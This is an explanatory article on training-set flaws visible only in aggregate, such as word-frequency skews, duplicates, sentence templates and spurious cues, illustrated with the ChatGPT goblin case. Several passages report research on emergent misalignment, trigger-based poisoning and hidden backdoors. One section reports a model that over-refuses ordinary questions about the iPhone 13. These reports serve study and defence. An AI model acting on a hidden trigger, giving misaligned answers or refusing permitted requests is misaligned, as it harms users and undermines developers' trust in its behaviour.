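# Training set properties that exist only in aggregate, and how to audit for them

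## What it means for a flaw to exist only in aggregate

Training sets for language models can hold millions of examples, which are usually checked one at a time to decide whether each is good enough to keep. These checks miss facts about how often something occurs across the set, or what it occurs with. An aggregate property is a fact about a whole training set that nobody can recover from separate judgments of its examples. Most aggregate properties are harmless, but some give the trained model habits that the makers of the set never wanted.

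Suppose a thousand professors each write a reference letter for a student. Every letter is accurate and fair, but overall the professors tend to call the men "brilliant" and the women "diligent". A reader of any one letter will find nothing to correct, because "diligent" is praise and the student may well be diligent. Only someone who sorts the letters by gender and counts the words will notice the pattern. A model that learns to write letters from this collection will reproduce the pattern.

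Real letters show something close to this. Researchers who study them distinguish "standout" words, such as "superb", from "grindstone" words, which praise hard work. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 886 letters for chemistry and biochemistry faculty in which the men got more standout words and fewer grindstone words than the women. It also cites a study of 735 radiology applicants in which the language of leadership and assertiveness was more common for the women, so the direction of the difference can't be assumed without counting. *Contextualizing gender disparities in online teaching evaluations for professors* reports a similar pattern in student reviews. Among reviews that all gave five stars, the adjectives that set men apart include "brilliant" and "knowledgeable", and those that set women apart include "caring"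 and "helpful".

Language models write this way too, presumably because people do. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for a letter about a student called Kelly and another about a student called Joseph. ChatGPT described Kelly as a well-liked member of her community and Joseph as a natural leader.

### How training sets come together

A language model first learns to predict text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of building six open models, reports that the largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It was then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text,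 in a stage called mid-training.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference data pairs two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training on it makes responses like the chosen one more probable than those like the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

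Developers combine these methods in different ways. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists about 2.9 million SFT examples, then 150,000 preference pairs for DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, skips DPO and follows SFT with six RL stages for particular skills, then a final RL stage that rewards open-ended quality.

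Developers almost always assemble a post-training set from separate parts. Chang and colleagues drew their 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, and other language models had written many of the responses. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts chunks, each collected or generated for a single purpose, such as teaching the model to refuse or to write code. Each chunk has its own phrasing and layout, which its makers may never have thought about. Once the chunks are combined, the model can use these accidental differences to tell one kind of task from another. Murray and colleagues write that the "aggregate dataset may not be audited as a whole".

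Chang and colleagues describe thorough checks of individual examples, but each check compares an example with a rule or a test question, never with the other nine million examples. Validators look for unbalanced tags and turns in the wrong order. A filter removed 4,187 examples that shared too many phrases with the tests on which the team will report scores.

### A definition

A per-example test *f* takes one example *x* and returns pass or fail. The test may be a person with guidelines, a keyword filter or a language model acting as judge. Per-example review applies *f* to every example in a set *D* and accepts *D* if they all pass.

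Let *P* be a property of whole sets, such as the share of women's letters that contain "diligent". *P* is an aggregate property, relative to a per-example review *f*, if there are two sets *D* and *D′* such that every example in both passes *f* but *P*(*D*) ≠ *P*(*D′*). For example, "brilliant" might describe men and women equally often in one pile of letters, while its use depends on gender in another. Every letter in both piles passes, so the review cannot distinguish the two piles.

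The phrase "relative to *f*" matters because what counts as visible depends on the reviewer. Only a reviewer who can read code would reject a set of programs for having security holes. A reviewer could even eliminate the letters problem by rejecting every letter that contains "brilliant" or "diligent", but this would also reject many honest letters.

Some aggregate properties can be measured by asking a yes/no question about each example and counting the answers, though thinking of the right question is the hard part. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) defines the property of interest in this way, as the share of examples for which the answer is yes, such as the share of female patients in a set of conversations with doctors. Other properties can't be reduced to one count because they depend on how examples combine.

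The aggregate properties known to affect language models fall roughly into five kinds:

- Skewed or repeated content: a topic, a phrase or a whole document takes up more of the set than its makers intended.
- Cues correlated with behaviour: some feature of the prompt, such as formal wording, goes with one sort of response far more often than it would by chance.
- Differences between chosen and rejected responses: the chosen ones share a trait, such as length, that nobody meant to reward.
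- Facts that mean something only together: harmless statements in separate examples jointly imply something that none of them states.
- Faint statistical leanings: thousands of examples tilt slightly the same way, as in subliminal learning, where a trait passes from a teacher model to its student through data that never mentions it.

Omissions are also aggregate flaws. A training set may lack examples showing where a behaviour should stop, and a reviewer can't detect that gap by reading any single example.

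### Testing the definition on hard cases

The best-known case of training data going wrong is not an aggregate flaw. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with responses that contained security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also got it by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, but not by training on matching sets of correct responses.

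A reviewer who knows what to look for can see the flaw in each insecure program, and deleting all of those programs removes the problem. Nobody foresaw the effect of training on them, however. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists insecure code among its examples of data with unexpected effects, and its definition requires that a human reading the data would not anticipate what it does to the model. Whether a reader can predict the effect is a separate question from whether the evidence lies in individual examples or only in the whole set. The flaw in the reference letters, for instance, is visible only in the whole set, but the result would surprise nobody.

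The effect of insecure code does depend on aggregate properties of the training set, namely the code's share of the set and what the other examples contain. Wang and colleagues held the set at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice, but only at 75% for code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) instead mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a mix with only 20% insecure code produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A reviewer can find the bad examples one by one, but needs to know the composition of the set to explain when misalignment appears.

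If one harmless document appears 500 times in a training set, every copy passes review, because the repetition is a property of the aggregate. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) randomly inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pre-training data, from zero to 256 times each, and found that how well a model memorized a text depended on the text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password that occurs once is memorized better in a small corpus than in a large one. Software that removes duplicates catches this kind of repetition, but it has to compare examples with one another, so it is not per-example review.

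Examples that teach a model to respond to a rare trigger phrase can be bad individually or only in aggregate. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which a dish contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if it contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o trained on the set gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The rule linking poison to fish exists only across the set, but each poisoned recipe is visibly bad, so a reviewer who removes them also removes the trigger without needing to know about it. If the trigger phrase instead led to something acceptable, such as warm praise for a certain company, every example would pass review, and the flaw would be detectable only from how the phrase and the praise occur together across the set.

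A missing counterexample fits the definition. Murray and colleagues found that a model trained to correct false claims about who invented what began to deny true ones, and that adding examples in which the model accepts a true claim reduced the problem. Every example can pass review in both the set with those additions and the set without them, yet training on the two sets produces different models.

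### Why training responds to the aggregate

Training a model to imitate examples also trains it to match how often they use a word, regardless of how good each example is. Suppose 1,000 identical prompts ask for a letter about a woman, and 300 of the letters contain the word "brilliant". If *p* is the probability that the model uses the word, the training loss for using or omitting it is −300 log *p* − 700 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.3. If 500 of the letters had contained the word, the loss would be smallest at *p* = 0.5.

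The model approaches that goal in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples (4,096 sequences in Chang and colleagues' SFT), computes the parameter change that would make each example's response more probable, and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum of these changes. Changes due to the quirks of single examples point in all directions and largely cancel, while changes due to what the examples have in common add up.

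Suppose each example pushes the model towards some trait by an amount *m* + *e*, where *m* is a small constant lean and *e* is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, independent across examples. Over *n* examples, the lean adds up to *nm*, but the noise typically adds up to only about √*n* × *s* because it partly cancels out. Here is the result for *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 1.

| Examples summed | Total lean | Typical noise | Ratio |
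|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 205 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |

Someone who looks at single examples has almost nothing to go on. The standard measure here is the AUC: the chance that a random example from the leaning set scores higher on the trait than a random example from a neutral set. A coin toss gives 0.5. With normally distributed scores and a lean of 0.05, even the best classifier of single examples reaches only Φ(0.05/√2), or about 0.51, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yet the mean of 10,000 examples has a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so a mean of 0.05 stands five standard errors from zero, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries. (If the neutral baseline also has to come from a sample of 10,000, the figure drops to about 3.5.)

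Reading a handful of examples together hardly helps. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, by Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues, describes the common practice of giving a language model a few examples to judge. With 20 examples, the noise is still more than four times the lean. A single batch in the Amazon recipe is well above the size at which the lean exceeds the noise.

Recommendation letters show how weak the evidence in one document can be. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, removed explicit signs of gender from 8,992 letters for a medical residency and trained models to guess the applicant's gender from the remaining text. The best accuracy was 68%, slightly less than a model would get by always guessing "man", because 69% of the letters were for men. The paper still reports better-than-chance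 results on a measure that weighs both genders equally, and words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were associated with women.

The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can establish from a small set. Wan and colleagues test for bias by dividing the difference between the men's and women's average scores by √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of letters. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a gap of 0.019 in the share of assertive, "agentic" language between career essays that a model wrote about men and about women, with no instruction to favour either. Suppose the standard deviation between essays were 0.16. With 400 essays for each gender, a gap of that size would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. With 1,600 for each, the same gap would be 3.4 standard errors from zero.

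Examples in real training sets are not fully independent. Those that one model wrote for one chunk share quirks, so their noise cancels more slowly than √*n* suggests, and a quirk they all share is itself a lean. The sum also runs over tokens, so long examples count for more. In the Amazon mix, mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of the set but 49.1% of the tokens that the model learns to produce. Leans can cancel as well as add. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that almost any example has a small positive or negative correlation with almost any behaviour, even when the two look unrelated. When they selected the examples with the strongest positive correlation from an ordinary preference dataset, the sum was large enough to produce the behaviour.

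## Skewed frequencies and repeated structures

The simplest aggregate properties are frequencies. One is the share of the training set devoted to some content, such as the percentage of responses about cooking. Another is recurrence, where the same form appears in many examples, whatever their topic. The form may be a whole document, a document with a few names changed, a sentence pattern or a stock opening line.

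A topic can take up a large share of a training set without much repeated text. Recipes by ten thousand different cooks, for example, may make cooking a large share of the set with hardly a repeated sentence. Text can also recur when no topic is common. If one model answers questions on ten thousand subjects and begins every answer with "Great question!", no subject has a large share, but the phrase appears in every example. An auditor could find the large share of cooking in a table of topics, but would need to check for repeated text to find the phrase.

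### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a skew that got into a widely used product. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. A single "little goblin" is harmless, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject a response containing it.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which nobody found alarming at the time.

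The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the rest ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)). Some of that gap could be due to the users, since people who pick a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

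OpenAI also used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, checking those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage doesn't show how large the bonus was, but training applies a reward repeatedly, so even a small bonus adds up.

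OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblins became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful responses mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of its responses as SFT data, and training on that data further increases its use of the word. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It then found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same pattern, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

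The evidence for the spread is good, but OpenAI doesn't report a training run that left out only the creature examples. So it is unclear how much of the spread came through the SFT data and how much came directly from the reward. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Once someone knows which words to look for, a filter that reads one example at a time can remove them, though it also removes some legitimate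 mentions of frogs. Identifying the words required counting, as well as a researcher who happened to notice the pattern.

### Copies and near-copies

Duplicated text is the simplest kind of repetition, and researchers have studied it the longest. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard text collections for duplicates. They found the same garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned sample of the web, although its makers had already removed duplicate paragraphs. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in a collection of news articles, but only 0.39% of Wikipedia pages. Many were pages that software had generated from templates, such as flight adverts that differ only in the cities and the months.

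Lee and colleagues used two methods to find them. One sorts every position in the whole collection by the text that follows it, so that identical passages end up side by side, and picks out any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The other estimates how similar two documents are. Let *s* be the number of five-token sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. The method flags the pair with probability

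1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

and then compares the flagged documents more carefully. The formula gives a 99.5% chance of flagging a pair with *s* = 0.8, a 30% chance at 0.7 and a 0.04% chance at 0.5. It suits documents that are nearly the same, and lets through those that share only a structure.

To measure the effect, the team trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without duplicates. They had each model generate text without a prompt and measured the share of tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. After one pass through the data, that share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original C4 and between 0.1% and 0.2% for the models trained on deduplicated versions. When the researchers gave the model trained on the original C4 the opening of a duplicated document, it reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. Removing duplicates didn't make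 the models worse at predicting other text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated data memorize less, and pointed out that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will catch every near-copy.

Repetition can also damage a model's performance on text that isn't repeated. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of a small sample. The sample was 1% of the total repeated 10 times, 0.1% repeated 100 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. Since the copies always filled the same share of the training set, any difference between runs was due to how often the sample was repeated.

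When 0.1% of the training data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repetitions did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range, the model can just barely memorize the repeated text and uses much of its capacity to do so. A sample repeated many thousands of times is presumably so small that memorizing it takes little capacity.

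Repeated data did the most damage to copying, the ability to continue a passage that has already appeared several times in the prompt. The researchers tested this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, models performed on ordinary text as if they were at most 15% smaller, but on this test as if they were up to three times smaller. Copying works on any text, including text the model has never seen, so this looks like a shift from general skills to memorization.

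Work on newer models supports the main results and refines them. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, and is more severe for larger models and smaller amounts of unique text. The model still learns something from repeated tokens as this harm grows. Memorization also grows faster than the number of copies, according to a review, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). More capable models don't always memorize more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorization increases with model size within a family, but that families differ widely, from almost 10% of the tested sequences for the StarCoder models to far less for the first OLMo models.

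Removing exact copies from a training set does not remove a fact that is repeated in different words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model memorizes by combining passages that only partly overlap. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models on differently worded versions of the same invented biographies, and an attacker could still extract personal details from these models. When a biography had appeared many times, an attacker who knew only the person's name could extract more from the larger model if it was trained on paraphrases than if it was trained on identical copies.

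### When the count matters more than the share

Having 500 copies of something may matter less in a larger training set, because more text dilutes them. Wei and colleagues found this with sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Timing also mattered. A model trained on the copies only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while a model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout.

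The share of the training mix that a kind of data makes up can determine whether a model learns it at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into web text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, and about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training barely helped. A smaller model, with biographies at 20% of its mix, was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

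Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Training uses a model's capacity where it lowers the total loss most, which is on web text when biographies are a small part of the mix. They found that the model learned more when they removed some of the biographies but kept biographies' share of the mix the same, so that each remaining fact came up more often.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a small, roughly fixed number of malicious documents can plant a hidden trigger in a language model, however much other data it trains on.

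A likely reason for the difference is competition between training examples. In the recommendation letters, each added letter about a woman that lacks the word "brilliant" makes the model less likely to use it. A trigger phrase that appears nowhere else has no competing examples. Every example containing the phrase reinforces the same association, however small their share of the whole set, and more data on other subjects doesn't change that. One association also takes up very little capacity, whereas the smaller model in the biography experiment had to store facts about 320,000 people.

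Absolute counts therefore matter most for content on a subject that nothing else in the training set covers. Percentages hide such content. For example, Tülu 3, an open post-training dataset, has 240 prompts about the model's own identity, a share that would round to 0% in most tables.

The number of copies needed also depends on what the model already tended to write. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. They then added a single metaphor for each of five topics, such as time and doubt, and asked the model for new ones. The added metaphor's image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers when it was already the model's most common image for the topic, and in 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common.

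A single example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. The model adopted an implausible image for time only after five to seven copies. Training could pass over the data up to 15 times, so the model could see even one copy repeatedly. The same number of copies can have a large effect or none, so an auditor can't set a single number above which content is dangerous.

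### Sentence templates

Two sentences can share a structure with hardly a word in common, and software that looks for shared wording will not connect them. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word in a collection of texts with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences of four to eight, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the template article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

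When the researchers asked models to summarize film reviews, 95% of the summaries contained at least one template six words long, compared with 38% of human-written texts. Longer texts are more likely to contain a template, so the study also reports templates per word. Here are both measures for some of the sources.

| Writer of the film summaries | Summaries with a template | Templates per word |
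|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46.4% | 0.040 |
| OLMo 7B | 97.0% | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 0.041 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.0% | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.3% | 0.123 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.2% | 0.151 |

After adjusting for length, the gap in template use between people and models nearly disappears for OLMo and GPT-4o but remains large for the biggest Llama models. Larger models aren't necessarily more varied, since templates per word increased with size within the Llama 2 family. Template use also depends on the kind of text. Reviews of medical evidence follow strict conventions, and 83.3% of the human-written ones contained a template.

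Most of the templates come from pre-training. About three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the most common patterns in a 10-billion-token sample of its public training data, compared with 34% of random sequences that weren't templates. The model had already learned them by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens.

OLMo produced templates especially often when asked for synthetic training data. At least one template appeared in 99.1% of the texts it wrote from instructions that other developers had used to generate textbooks, stories and blog posts, compared with 82.6% of its continuations of random passages from its pre-training data. The difference in templates per word was smaller, at 0.014 against 0.012.

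A template can mislead a model when it is associated with one subject, though otherwise it may only make writing dull. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located. It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech, so it is responding partly to the question's grammar.

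To test whether training data can cause this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. Accuracy fell to 40% when a fact appeared in another type's pattern, although all the patterns were neutral ways to say that two things are related. Accuracy stayed at 93% when the researchers replaced key words in the usual pattern with their opposites, but dropped to 13% with random words, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

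Their evidence on models already in use is weaker. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with reworded versions of some prompt templates and 36% with reworded versions of others. The researchers also report that borrowed sentence patterns could weaken refusals. But they had sorted the prompts by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so some gap would appear anyway because some prompts are harder. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset the templates came from, and they tested no reasoning models.

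### Sameness in data that models write

Language models now write much of the data for post-training, and they repeat themselves in a way that human contributors don't. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes this to missing memory. When a developer sends a model thousands of separate requests, the model can't see its earlier answers, so it keeps returning to the most likely ones. Suppose a model names the hero Elena in one of every ten stories. In 50,000 requests for a story, it will produce about 5,000 Elenas, and each story will look fine on its own. Making the model choose words more randomly does little to change which ideas it expresses.

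*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that synthetic text clusters around typical patterns and varies less than human writing. The variation can keep shrinking if each generation of models trains on the output of the one before.

Using several models to write the data might seem an obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on the kind of sameness. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 responses per model to each prompt. For each of 25 measures they calculated the average distance between two responses to the same prompt from one model (*D*ₛₐₘₑ), between responses to the same prompt from different models (*D*ₒₜₕₑᵣ), and between responses picked at random (*D*ᵣₐₙ). They combined the three in one score:

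*N* = (*D*ᵣₐₙ − *D*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (*D*ᵣₐₙ − *D*ₛₐₘₑ)

An *N* of 1 means that another model's response is as similar as a second response from the same model, and an *N* of 0 means that it is no more similar than a random text. *N* was 0.905 for overall meaning, measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts), 0.115 for the opening phrase, and 0.101 for the closing phrase. A developer who mixes data from several models should therefore get more varied greetings and sign-offs, but not many more ideas.

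Newer models repeat themselves more. From 2024 to 2026, across five model families, the distance between responses from the same model shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while the distance between different models grew on 14 of 21. A training set written by one recent model is therefore likely to have stronger habits than one written by its predecessor, and to differ more from sets written by other models.

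Researchers still dispute how alike models are in substance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an influential claim that language models converge on the same few ideas. Its analysis contradicted the claim's best-known example, that metaphors about time fall into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that much of the measured similarity arises because all the responses answer the same prompt. Changing the prompt also made responses more varied. Some similarity remained, and they don't settle whether the broader claim is true. Qiu and colleagues add that embedding scores match human judgments of meaning less well than sentence-by-sentence comparison does. That comparison still gave a fairly high *N* of 0.805.

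Stock phrases and stock ideas also seem to enter at different stages. In the two post-training pipelines that Qiu and colleagues followed, each model's characteristic conventions appeared during SFT. Fortier and colleagues found that responses were already very similar after SFT and became only slightly more so after preference training and reinforcement learning. But after training on 30 metaphors about other subjects, their model repeatedly used certain images for time and doubt, so those preferences must have come from pre-training. The makers of an SFT set can probably reduce repeated openings a good deal by varying them, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied SFT data alone would do the same for repeated ideas.

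### When emphasis becomes a flaw

Much skew is deliberate, and a training set without any would teach very little. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) notes that the makers of GPT-3 sampled their best sources more heavily than the rest. The biography experiments suggest this was sensible, because a model may learn nothing from valuable text that makes up too little of the mix. Similarly, a set meant to teach refusals should contain far more of them than ordinary conversation does. Repetition can also be useful. Lee and colleagues point out that people may want a model to know a famous quotation word for word, and that deleting repeated text can remove the lines that credit an author.

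An unusual frequency is therefore a flaw only when it changes the model's behaviour where the makers didn't want a change, or when it weakens other abilities by more than it is worth. OpenAI wanted playful language from the Nerdy personality, but it had not asked for goblins and did not want them in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy. Repeated text can weaken other abilities even when the text is excellent, which is why Hernandez and colleagues warned developers of large models about repeating Wikipedia and books too often.

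The makers of a set can prepare for this by writing down what they mean to emphasize, when the model should show it, and roughly how often. A statistical test can show that a phrase is more common in one set than in another, but the right frequency depends on the purpose. A template that appears in 83% of medical reviews is normal for the genre, while the same rate in short stories would be a reason to look at how they were produced. Unplanned habits, such as the goblins, have no intended frequency to check against, and an auditor has to discover the habit before anyone can decide how much is too much.

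## Cues that happen to accompany a behaviour

The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, includes several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the iPhone 13. Their creators presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but Murray and colleagues found that the trained model also refuses a range of ordinary questions about the phone. The examples don't distinguish between refusing requests for confidential information and refusing any prompt that mentions the iPhone 13, because both rules produce the same responses to them.

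A cue is any feature of the input, such as its wording or formatting, that a model can use to decide how to behave. Many cues are good ones, such as the word "Python" in a request, which is a good reason to reply with code. A cue is spurious when it accompanies a behaviour in the training set but changing the cue alone would not change which response is right. For example, a question about battery life deserves an answer whichever phone it concerns, so the phone's name would be a spurious cue for whether to answer.

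Training can separate the reason for a behaviour from a cue that accompanies it only if some examples contain one without the other. Suppose a training set contains only prompts with both, where the model should refuse, and prompts with neither, where it should help. The rules "refuse when the reason is present" and "refuse when the cue is present" then give the same training loss, and the model will learn whichever is easier. Prompts with the cue but not the reason would distinguish the two rules, but people collecting refusals have little incentive to write them. Murray and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the data shows that a behaviour should occur but seldom shows where it should stop.

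### Solving a problem from half of it

Researchers documented such cues in detail in 2018, in a task called natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model must classify whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers read photo captions and, for each caption, wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It implies that at least three people are on the dock, leaves open whether she is supporting her family, and contradicts the claim that she isn't taking money for her sticks.

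In natural language inference, the label describes how a premise and a hypothesis are related, so neither sentence alone should reveal it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also used only the hypotheses. Their classifier reached 69% on SNLI and did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried. On one of those six, it scored 87%, while the best published system scored 81%.

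The workers had developed habits that let them write quickly. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody", or "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity. Many of the photos showed dogs, so they also contradicted captions by writing about cats. To write something the caption implied, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words. To write something the caption neither implied nor contradicted, they added a detail or a purpose. This made the sentences longer, so half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were of this kind. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs that a hypothesis was implied by its caption.

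Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts and pointed out that they "do not render any particular example incorrect". The problem is how the examples are distributed, and deleting the most revealing ones may just shift it. If an editor removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear only in the other two groups and become a cue for them instead.

The leading models of the time apparently relied on the artifacts. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93% on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 73% on the rest, though the rest may also be harder for other reasons. Hypotheses written by language models contain similar artifacts. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much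 better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones. The models seem to produce some of the same artifacts, so mixing data from several of them may not remove the cues.

### Should any single word predict the answer?

If "nobody" should not give away a contradiction, perhaps no word should give away any label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend this claim for every complex task that requires understanding language. Their argument has four steps:

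1. A sentence gets its meaning from how its words combine. "Amazing" can appear in praise, in a denial or in sarcasm.
2. A competent reader therefore doesn't judge a film review from the word "amazing" alone.
3. Data for testing or teaching this competence should give no advantage to a model that looks at single words. If there are *k* possible labels, *p*(label | word) should equal 1/*k* for every word.
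4. Any word that makes one label more likely than another is therefore a spurious cue.

Context can reverse the meaning of a word, but how a competent reader judges is a weak basis for concluding what the data should look like. A reader who knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic may still expect praise on seeing it, and will usually be right.

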